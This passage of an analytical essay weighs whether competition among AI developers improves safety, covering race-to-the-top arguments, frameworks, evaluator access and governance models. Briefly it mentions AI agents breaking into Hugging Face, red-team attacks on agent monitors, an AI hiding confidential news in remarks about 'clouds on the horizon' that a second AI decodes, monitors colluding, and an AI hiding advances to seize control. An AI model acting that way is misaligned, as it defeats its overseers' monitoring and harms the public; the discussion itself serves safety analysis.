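Economists disagree even about whether competition makes banks more or less careful. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that it makes them reckless by leaving them less to lose. Suppose a bank's owners have invested $5 million and expect another $20 million in future profits. They could take a gamble that is equally likely to earn them $10 million or ruin the bank. They refuse, because ruin would cost them $25 million. If competition reduces their expected future profits to $2 million, ruin costs them only $7 million and they accept. Deposit insurance covers the savers' losses, so savers have little reason to object. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that those depositors considered them safer.

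Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that borrowers choose risks too. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans. Its borrowers then keep less of the profit from a safe project, so they try riskier ones, and more of them fail to repay. In their model, more competition therefore makes banks safer.

AI developers may face both of the pressures that Keeley's bankers faced. A company with large, secure profits has a lot to lose from a disaster, but in the race models a large prize that nobody has won yet makes companies hurry.

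Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can randomly assign people to compete. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams to propose ways of testing whether competition makes people act less morally, then ran 45 randomly chosen designs online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition worsened behaviour by slightly less than a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time.

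The results also depended heavily on the design. The true effects varied between experiments by about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single experiment, so one experiment is weak evidence about competition in general. The small average effect makes it hard to believe that competition reliably corrupts people. But the participants played for small sums over a short time, and nobody went bankrupt, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about selection.

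### When buyers reward safety

The industries differ in who judges quality and who suffers when it is poor.

| | What the paying customer wants | Who suffers from poor work | When failures show | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emissions tests** | A pass | People who breathe the air | Almost never traced to a garage | Worse |
| **Corporate credit ratings** | A high rating | Investors | Often years later | Worse, but disputed |
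| **English hospitals after 2006** | Good treatment | Patients | Within weeks | Mostly better |
| **Banks** | Cheap loans and safe savings | Owners, insurers and taxpayers | Mostly in rare crises | Disputed |

As with dishonest AI, buyers punish poor work when they can see it and it harms them, and competition lets them switch to another seller. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies involved in misconduct later did significantly worse in their markets only if they faced competitive pressure. Companies facing such pressure also spent more on safety and had fewer injuries.

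An unreliable AI product should therefore do badly in a competitive market. Suppose one company's AI bookkeeper makes a mistake in 1 percent of its tasks and a rival's in 10 percent. The rival's has a 99.5 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first 50 tasks. A business that checks its accounts will soon know which to buy, and will pay for the mistakes itself if it chooses badly.

Suppose two developers differ only in their annual risk of causing a catastrophe, which is 0.1 percent for the careful one and 1 percent for the reckless one. After ten years, the reckless developer still has a 90 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. Someone who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or reckless should be only 52 percent confident that it is careful after ten years without a catastrophe. Customers would therefore learn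 very little by waiting. Most of the victims might also be people who never bought anything from either company.

Making developers liable for the harm would help, but only up to what they can pay. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, reducing the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year prevents $9 billion of expected damage annually. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the same precaution saves its owners $900 million a year. If the precaution costs $3 billion, they have no financial reason to take it. The government could require insurance for the full amount, but insurers would have no past catastrophes on which to base their prices.

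Outside inspectors could judge risks that customers can't see. But if developers choose and pay the inspectors, an inspector who fails a model may lose a client, just as a garage can lose a customer by failing a car. More inspectors would then make it easier to find a lenient one. The difference between New York's older and newer cars suggests that hard-to-fake tests would help. A regulator could also assign inspectors instead of letting developers choose them.

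Customers' demands could still reduce the risk of a catastrophe indirectly. Heart-attack patients gained from the 2006 reform, although hospitals weren't competing for them, because better management helped the whole hospital. Similarly, an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a nuisance to its owner today and might be a danger to everyone if it were more capable, so a developer who fixes that fault to please customers may also make a catastrophe less likely. The hospitals of the 1990s are a better comparison when the safety that customers want and the safety that prevents catastrophes draw on the same staff and have little else in common. Few customers will pay more for a model because it refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, so a developer short of engineers may move them from preventing such misuse to fixing faults that customers complain about.

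## The argument for a race to the top on safety

Customers may not pay for protection against rare catastrophes, but a developer might still want that protection to attract staff or avoid looking careless next to a rival. Anthropic has built its strategy on this possibility, hoping for a race to the top in which developers keep improving a safety standard to match or beat one another.

Amodei restated the argument in November 2026. He argues that when a developer shows that a safety practice is workable, talented people, and sometimes customers, prefer that developer, and rivals adopt the practice to avoid losing them. He wants to change how the whole industry builds AI, so that the world faces less risk than if Anthropic didn't exist. He stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

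### When a rival will copy

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for the same engineers and customers. A safety practice costs $10 million a year. If only one developer adopts it, that developer takes $30 million worth of talent and business from the other. The table shows the result for each in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| Practice costs $10 million | B adopts it | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
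| **A adopts it** | −10, −10 | 20, −30 |
| **A doesn't** | −30, 20 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does better by adopting the practice whatever the other does, but both end up $10 million worse off than if neither had adopted it. So this race to the top is itself a multipolar trap, like a price war that benefits shoppers. The public gets safer AI, but the developers would gain by agreeing to drop the practice.

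If the practice costs more than $30 million, neither developer adopts it, however much harm it would prevent. A selfish developer would also fake the practice if publishing a $1 million document impressed recruits and customers just as much.

### Talent, customers and published research

Amodei's best evidence comes from hiring. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since a few researchers can matter a great deal to a developer, but he is relying on memory, has a stake in the claim, and doesn't name the practices.

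Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Safety-minded staff may also be unhappy at every developer. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. If such people leave the industry, no developer can recruit them by being slightly better than the rest.

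Customers can undermine a race to the top on safety, because a buyer who dislikes a safeguard can go to a developer that doesn't have it. In July 2025 the US Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement that Amodei valued at $200 million. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, is committed to military AI "without ideological constraints".

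Publishing a technique also helps by making it cheaper to copy. In the example, rivals won't adopt a practice that costs $50 million, but they will if published research cuts the cost to $20 million, even if they care no more about safety than before.

Outside evaluators can also bring a method from one company to another. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both tests found new weaknesses. But between the two reports, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI had reasons of its own to want its monitoring tested.

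### Public information and law

A developer can also publish what it knows about the dangers of its models, which helps outsiders judge the whole industry. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible. METR has since reviewed several more of the company's risk reports.

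Such disclosures can have effects even if no rival imitates them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. The report worried researchers, and some people in the field are calling for regulation. But the company that discloses most may attract the most criticism, which gives its rivals a reason not to disclose.

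Voluntary practices can become law. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies similar to Anthropic's. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he added that legislation might become necessary because companies' incentive to disclose could change as their models grew more powerful. Sceptics share his concern, doubting that competition will keep rewarding openness when the stakes are highest.

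A practice that leading companies already follow is easier to legislate. Lawmakers can see that it works, and those companies lose little when the law requires others to follow it too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a revenue threshold of $500 million a year to spare smaller companies, according to Lawfare.

However, a company that helps write the law may set the standard too low. In autumn 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. It would have overridden some state laws on AI safety, and Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the federal standard it offered in return was too weak. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state law. By November,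 Amodei was writing that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum standard and states should be free to go further in most areas.

### How safety frameworks spread

The strongest historical evidence for a race to the top is the spread of frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will need if a model has them. Anthropic adopted the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

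Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit in February 2025. By then, according to METR, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had such policies, as did the first three companies. California has since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

OpenAI's framework appeared only three months after Anthropic's and before either the Seoul promise or the law, so imitation is a reasonable explanation. But both companies could have got the idea elsewhere. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting responsible scaling policies in the month Anthropic adopted one, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* mentions informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The British government was also pressing developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Several later frameworks, including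 Meta's and xAI's, came out in the month of the Seoul deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced those companies more than competition with Anthropic did.

The idea also didn't spread to every company. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, although Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul promise.

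A promise to stop is potentially the most expensive part of a framework, and the part that has lasted least well. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic can't have started the trend, because OpenAI added its clause about rivals' behaviour ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Still, if a respected developer's example can lead others to raise their standards, it can presumably also make it easier for them to back down.

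### What independent graders found

If developers were copying one another's best safety practices, their independent safety grades should have risen, and the lowest-graded companies should have caught up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The last two columns show the experts' grades for safety frameworks and for readiness to manage extreme risks from future AI.

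| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Frameworks | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose. Four companies' grades fell, although OpenAI's score of 2.28 was barely below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. Most of the laggards fell further behind Anthropic.

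The two editions aren't perfectly comparable. The institute added one expert to the panel and two measures, covering safety incidents and military use. Experts may also demand more of a company as its AI becomes more dangerous, so a company could improve and still keep the same grade. The institute also has its own position. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause, and one of its 37 measures is whether a company has endorsed calls to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

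The reviewers did find improvements. Meta ran more tests, internally and with outsiders, and two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

But the frameworks rarely include measurable triggers for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal safety group. Almost no company had a genuinely independent body review its safety tests, and none ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm. On this evidence, companies have produced safety documents faster than they have raised their safety standards.

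### The promise of embedded evaluators

After these grades were given, Anthropic made a more ambitious promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company on 12 September to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By contrast, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published about it.

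OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same thing that day. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's plan, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a commitment to evaluators only from Altman.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

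| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves contacts in advance |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
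| **Publication** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Even Anthropic needed some persuading to loosen its control over what evaluators could publish. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had sought significant control, and Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

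OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower than Apollo's or less clearly defined. METR will examine a single large training run, and a second project is still under discussion. Transluce has six weeks to assess some of OpenAI's tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, though that was the main purpose of embedding evaluators.

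Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluators' teams. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them employee-like access. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

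So far, OpenAI has copied the label more fully than the practice, but even a partial copy can be an improvement. Apollo can publish an unfavourable finding and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, whereas in June METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post. Publishing the terms also let critics compare them with Altman's promise, which makes the label less useful for impressing recruits when the practice doesn't match it.

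### Does a good example justify another racer?

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence on other companies' safety practices but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains are too small to justify the extra speed.

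In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, adding a fourth team raises the chance of catastrophe from 33 to 50 percent if *μ* is 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. The newcomer's techniques and example would have to cut that 50 percent risk by a third just to offset the harm of its joining. A newcomer that was more careful than the others would add less risk, but the model assumes that all teams are alike.

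Amodei replies that if careful developers stay out, the world either loses the benefits of AI or leaves AI to authoritarian states. He also claims that Anthropic often puts its mission before revenue. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

The argument about authoritarian states is a reason for some careful company to build advanced AI. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to try to stay ahead of OpenAI, since Amodei himself says a race to the top still works to some extent when the careful company isn't leading. A company slightly behind the leader could publish the same research and hire many of the same people while putting less pressure on rivals to hurry.

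Anthropic does not now claim that setting an example is enough. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that even transparency laws were insufficient, and in his September essay he called on governments to require other leading developers to accept embedded evaluators.

### How to tell imitation from other causes

Altman's same-day promise looks like imitation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed to independent assessments, came 17 days later, so it can't explain the timing. But the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the whole industry and may have prompted the promise instead. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in the preceding weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

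OpenAI had also worked with outside assessors before. It described this work in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and gave advice on designing such tests in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's example therefore probably determined when Altman made his promise and how he worded it, but OpenAI might have brought in more evaluators anyway.

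The cause of the November agreements is harder to identify. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. California sued OpenAI over its safety record at about the same time, but the company must have begun negotiating with the four organisations before the lawsuit.

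Better evidence would come from comparing companies that face the same laws and alarming news but differ in how much they compete with Anthropic for staff. If imitation works through hiring, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should copy its practices soonest. Internal messages could show whether managers changed a policy after candidates rejected their offers. The argument would also be stronger if rivals copied details that no law requires, such as METR's right to dispute redactions in public, and kept them after public alarm had faded.

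Safety practices that require a developer to sacrifice something are a harder test of the argument. Amodei publicised Anthropic's six-week training delay in the hope that it would be useful to others, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If OpenAI delayed its own training by a similar period, with no new law or incident to explain the decision, that would be much stronger evidence of a race to the top than another published framework.

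## How many independent actors check one another and spread risk

Rival AI developers can also protect the public without copying one another's safety practices. Customers can leave a bad company, and its competitors have a reason to publicise its failures. Companies that build AI in different ways may not all make the same mistake, and many developers working separately on a problem may find an answer that one planner would miss.

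### Leaving a bad provider and exposing it

The freedom to leave protects people most when leaving is easy. If a firm would have to spend $5,000 to move its records to another AI provider, its current provider can treat it almost $5,000 worse than a rival would before the firm has reason to switch. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wants to lower such costs. The news site CryptoNewz reports that he favours tools that plug into a platform without its owner's permission, such as filters that change what users see there. Leaving a country is much harder, because people may have to give up a job and a language, and another country has to admit them.

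Companies also look for faults in their competitors' products, but they may keep quiet about faults they share. University researchers, not rival carmakers, made the road measurements that helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. An AI developer might say little about a rival's weak safeguards if its own are no better. Having several developers still helps indirectly, because an employee who reports wrongdoing at one can look for work at another.

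Robin Hanson expects law and competition to control AI much as they control companies today. In Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he predicts that many organisations will supply many AIs, and that the best AI in each field will have similarly able competitors. He accepts that companies sometimes cheat customers or pollute, but considers such cases rare. New York's lenient emissions tests are a reason to doubt that they are rare.

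*Can't we limit damage from AI systems* objects that Hanson's argument works only while AI systems obey the law. Customers can't switch to a rival's AI once the one they use has disabled the army and the courts. Hanson doubts that any AI could get so far ahead. To do so, one project would need an unusually large advance that improved many abilities at once and stayed secret for a long time. He thinks each of these conditions is rare, and that all three together should be rarer still. But they may have a common cause, because a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could make a large, broad advance and would have good reason to hide it.

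### Competition as a way of finding things out

*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) argues that a contest makes sense only when nobody knows the result in advance. A central planner can use only what the planner knows, whereas a market uses scattered knowledge that its participants may be unable to put into words. Participants learn largely through disappointment, as when a company can't sell its product at the price it expected and has to change its plans.

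Hayek admits that this process is expensive, and that nobody can measure how well it works in the cases that matter, because measuring it would require already knowing the facts that competition was supposed to discover. He instead compares societies, and thinks that those that used competition have clearly done better historically.

*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) replies that innovations have unpredictable consequences, so a fast pace of discovery doesn't prove that competition serves the common good. This objection is especially important for advanced AI, because a disaster could kill the people who would otherwise learn from it. When a coding assistant fails, by contrast, its maker loses money and everyone else learns what to avoid.

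### One success or one failure

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a way to tell when having more actors helps. Under a best-shot rule, the largest individual contribution determines what everyone gets. If one laboratory finds a vaccine and shares it, everyone benefits even if the other laboratories fail. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as when a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section.

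Suppose each AI developer has a 20 percent chance of finding a safety method that all can use, and a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that nobody can contain. The last column of the table applies only if developers finish searching before they deploy anything, and any method they find completely prevents the disaster.

| Developers | At least one finds the method | At least one causes a disaster without the method | Overall chance of disaster |
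|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 59% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 93% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% | 0.4% |

Adding developers raises the overall risk at first, even if there is a perfect method to find. The risk falls below the level for one developer only when there are twelve. If developers deploy before the search is over, the third column is a better guide, and every additional developer raises the risk.

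Not every team that looks for a safety method has to deploy powerful AI. If ten teams search and only one deploys, the overall risk is about 0.2 percent. It therefore makes sense to encourage many independent groups to do safety research while limiting how many can release the most dangerous systems.

Developers may also leave the search to others. Suppose the method is worth 100 to each developer, whoever finds it, and a search costs 10. A lone searcher gains 20 on average, twice the cost. A fourth gains just over 10, because there is a 51 percent chance that the other three will fail. A fifth would gain only about 8. So four developers search, six wait, and the chance of success is 59 percent instead of 89. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in the laboratory that people leave the most work to others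 under a best-shot rule and the least under a weakest-link rule.

Under a weakest-link rule, someone who slacks lowers the result for everybody, including himself, so he has less reason to rely on others. This incentive gives little protection against a developer who underestimates the danger. If one of ten developers has a 30 percent risk of causing a disaster, the other nine could eliminate their own risks entirely and lower the total only from 42 percent to 30 percent.

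### When everyone makes the same mistake

These figures assume that each developer succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that a shared cause, such as a common training method, sometimes gives all ten the same result.

| How often a shared cause decides the result | At least one of ten finds the method | At least one of ten causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 89% | 18% |
| Half the time | 55% | 10% |
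| Always | 20% | 2% |

Similarity makes the search much less likely to succeed, because ten teams with the same idea are little better than one. It also makes a disaster less likely, but only because failures now happen together. The average number of developers that fail is the same in every row. Simultaneous failures are better if the first failure would destroy everything anyway, but much worse if the other developers could have contained it.

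Even a little similarity can make a system of backups much less reliable. Suppose ten AI systems watch for cyberattacks and each misses one attack in five. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss the same attack about once in 10 million attacks. If a shared blind spot determines whether they all catch or all miss one attack in ten, they will all miss about one in 50.

Most developers of leading AI models use similar network designs, train on much of the same public text and buy chips from a handful of suppliers. In a forum comment, Pruckowski observes that most kinds of software end up with only a few major versions, and he expects the same of AI. He mentions Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two flaws in widely shared software that left competing companies open to the same attacks. Nobody seems to have measured how often rival AI models would fail together in a crisis, so ten developers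 could offer as much protection as eight independent ones, or only as much as two.

A race to the top would make developers more alike, which can be good. If all ten developers adopted a method that cut their individual risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one disaster would fall below 5 percent, even if their remaining failures were independent. Copying a good prevention method therefore helps, but it is safer if some companies use different detection methods, since a second copy of the same one adds little.

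Markets may not supply enough variety on their own. Ethereum's community tries to stop any one program from running more than half of the network, so that a single bug can't affect most of it. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent of the network to under 45. Buterin attributes the drop to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than an automatic market process. Individual users usually prefer the most popular program because it has the most testing and support, even though everyone on the network benefits from variety.

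### AIs that keep one another in check

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) updates a book Duettmann wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson about cooperation between people and AI. They regard civilisation as already superintelligent because it combines the knowledge of billions of people, and they want AIs to participate in it rather than have one AI take it over. Their model is the US Constitution, which limits officials' powers and sets institutions against one another so that liberty doesn't depend on the good intentions of any of them.

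According to one argument, an AI has reason to respect the rules as long as everyone else together is much stronger, because it gains more from trade than it could by force. A company with 5 percent of the world's computing power would face the other 95 percent if it broke the rules, but a company with 45 percent might need only one ally to win.

AIs might also join forces against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has warned that many AIs could cooperate closely enough to act as one, a warning the blog Bayesian Investor discusses alongside the book. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, an earlier version of the book's AI chapter, describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal it. The AI could still talk about the weather, and when someone asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the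 horizon. A second AI worked out the hidden message. An AI assigned to monitor the first could pass on such messages instead of reporting them.

Even AIs that kept all their bargains might leave people out. One critic of *Gaming the Future* points out that voluntary exchange has done nothing for orangutans, who can't take part in it. *Gaming the Future* answers that people could still benefit from specialising and trading even if AI were better at everything. This is correct economics, but the gains could be too small to live on.

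A balance between many actors is easier to keep when defence takes few resources, because small actors can then survive without a powerful protector. Buterin calls his programme for speeding up defensive technology "d/acc". According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. In an interview with Wiblin (2024), Buterin lists four kinds of technology to speed up: physical protection, including satellite internet that keeps working in a war; protection from disease, such as vaccines and air filters; computer security; and tools that help people identify misinformation.

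*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may wipe out humanity. Buterin would rather make potential victims harder to hurt than hunt down every potential attacker, because hunting them all down would require a dominant power to watch everyone. He has also said that profit-seeking companies won't automatically develop the right technologies, a point Nielsen (2023) highlights in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. For example, an office that filters its air also protects strangers whom its workers would have infected, but those strangers don't pay for the filters.

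Critics reply that defences usually come after the harm. Governments acted against smog and acid rain only after people had suffered for years. A similar delay could be fatal with a weapon that spreads worldwide in a week, so Buterin's approach depends on people paying for defences before an attack.

### The case for a single power

One dishonest or careless actor is enough to cause some dangers, however many honest actors there are. This is largely why Alexander and others conclude that only a singleton can end a multipolar trap. A single owner of all thousand fish farms would run every filter, since each costs him $300 and saves him $1,000. Separate owners would need an enforcer for any pact. A member stronger than the enforcer could ignore the pact, while an enforcer able to overpower all the members together would already be the highest power on the lake.

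How much this proves depends on what counts as a singleton. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom includes even a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement. A treaty that reliably stopped cheating would then qualify, so the claim is true almost by definition and gives no reason to put one government or one AI in charge of everything. Countries also keep many agreements without a common ruler, because they would lose more from reduced cooperation than they would gain by breaking them. In an assurance game, they may need only to trust one another.

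A single power also has no rival to correct it. If every government had a 1 percent chance each year of irreparably ruining its territory, a world government would have a 63 percent chance of ruining the world within a century. With ten independent governments, the chance that all ten territories would be ruined in that time is only about 1 percent, and people could flee to the ones that survived. But if each government's mistake could ruin the whole world, ten governments would be almost certain to do it within the century. The case for many powers therefore depends on damage staying local.

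Buterin warns against trusting "the center" too much, and his example, according to the cryptocurrency site Bitcoinist, is the World Health Organization's early denial that Covid spread through the air. Other authorities and scientists could contradict the WHO, but a singleton could silence its critics. A singleton could also make its own mistakes harder to notice. A reader of Hanson's blog points out that if the whole world pauses a technology, no country is left to show what is lost by pausing.

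Trying to create a singleton could start a war. *Welcome New Players* argues that a state has reason to attack first if it expects a rival's AI to take over the world, and several states have nuclear weapons. War could break out even if such an AI were impossible, as long as enough people believed it was possible.

### Many centres under a few common rules

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, a middle course in which many authorities of different sizes make their own decisions but follow some shared rules and have ways to settle disputes. Their jurisdictions can overlap, so a city, a country and an international body may all regulate the same factory. Ostrom found communities that had managed fisheries and water in a similar way, without a single ruler.

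For AI, a common rule would be most useful against dangers that one actor could impose on everyone. Suppose a safety standard cuts each developer's risk of causing an uncontainable disaster from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Ten developers who follow it have a combined risk of about 2 percent, the same as one developer who doesn't. They can still build different products and have an 89 percent chance of finding the safety method in the earlier example. But if one of the ten ignores the standard, the combined risk almost doubles.

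Several overseers can enforce a rule better than one if they don't all use the same test. If each has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and their chances are independent, at least one of three will catch it about 88 percent of the time. They could also watch one another for bribery or abuse, whereas a sole overseer has no peers to do this.

Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, also accepts some common rules. Coinlive reports that his January 2025 essay supports legal liability for those who develop, deploy or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial-scale hardware.

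Polycentric governance is weakest at constraining its most powerful members. A standard achieves little if the two largest states exempt themselves, and any authority able to compel them might use its power for more than enforcing a few rules. Dividing that authority among several bodies would make it harder to abuse, but each body with a veto could also block action against a state that breaks the rules.

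## How earlier collective traps were escaped

The fish farmers on the lake needed a king to enforce their pact, but real fishermen have often managed without one. In the early 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets, so they worked out a rota. Every September the hundred or so licensed fishermen drew lots for a list of named sites. Each man then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west after that, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishermen could enforce the rota themselves, because a man who arrived for his day at a good site would find any intruder there.

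### Neighbours who keep watch

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 studies of shared fisheries, canals and similar resources, but only a small set gave enough detail to compare. Of the 44 groups of coastal fishermen in that set, 33 had rules about who could fish and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 worked well, a higher share than of government-run systems. A later comparison of 229 systems in Nepal also found that farmer-run systems tended to do better.

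The groups that organised themselves decided who could use the resource and how to share it, watched one another, and punished cheats. In the arrangements that lasted, punishments usually started small and grew if the cheating continued. Ostrom's team found no group that relied on permanent retaliation, which in the fish-farming example would have required 999 farmers to ruin themselves to punish one.

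Smaller punishments are enough to deter cheating when people are watched closely. If a fish farmer gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, and an outside inspector has a one-in-16 chance of catching him each month, only a fine above $4,784 will deter him. If his neighbours catch him half the time, a $600 fine is enough. In an experiment in rural Colombia, villagers decided how much to take from an imaginary shared forest. Those who faced an official limit and a one-in-16 chance of inspection took more than those who had no rule but could talk face to face.

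Local rules also fail. In laboratory games, strangers who can't communicate overuse a shared resource at least as much as theory predicts. In Bodrum, west of Alanya, small-boat fishers, trawler operators and newcomers never agreed on limits, and soon there were too many boats. Legal protection may not help either. A comparison of 163 forests found no difference in tree density between the 76 that were legally protected and the rest. Among 178 groups of forest users, those who monitored more had denser forests, though people may also guard a forest more carefully when it is in good condition.

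### A rule everybody wanted

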